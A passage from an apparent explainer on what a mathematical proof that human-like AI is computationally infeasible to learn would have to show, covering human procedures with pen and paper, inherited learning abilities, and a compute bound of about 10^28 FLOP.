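### What a valid lower bound would have to show

A valid proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some property that makes it hard to learn. Guerzhoy thinks such a proof is conceivable but doubts it would be easy to get. Nobody has a precise definition of "human-like", and a reduction would have to turn hard problems into examples of things people actually do.

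One idea is that people can carry out almost any procedure, such as working through a cipher by hand, including procedures whose results are practically impossible to predict from examples. Guerzhoy points out that working memory is too small for much of this, so people use pen and paper. The task may be much easier to learn if the training data include what they write down, and may be hard only because the data leave it out. Also, a program already exists for most of the procedures people follow, and a model can learn from the program. The proof would have to rest on a kind of behaviour that matters for general intelligence and stays hard to learn even with complete data.

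The proof would also have to account for children's learning. Anything people learn from experience can be learned by at least one method, the one their brains use, so the hard part would have to lie in what people inherit. The proof would have to show that engineers could not recover or replace this inherited part with little computation, whether by using any amount of data about human behaviour or by making a clever guess.

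If somebody proved this with Ingenia's low bar, the result would probably also cover AGI trained in other ways. A chess program that learned only by playing itself still chooses the moves good human players would choose far more often than a random player does. Similarly, a system that could do most people's jobs would act like a human far more often than chance, even if nobody had trained it to imitate people.

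Finally, the proof would need a numerical lower bound on the compute required for situations as long as the ones people face. A bound a little above 10²⁸ FLOP would be enough to show that nobody could build AGI in late 2026, provided it covered every method developers could use. To show that AGI will always be out of reach, the bound would have to exceed the amount of compute that physics allows. Computer scientists can't yet prove bounds like these even for the standard NP-hard problems, because nobody has proved that those problems are intractable.
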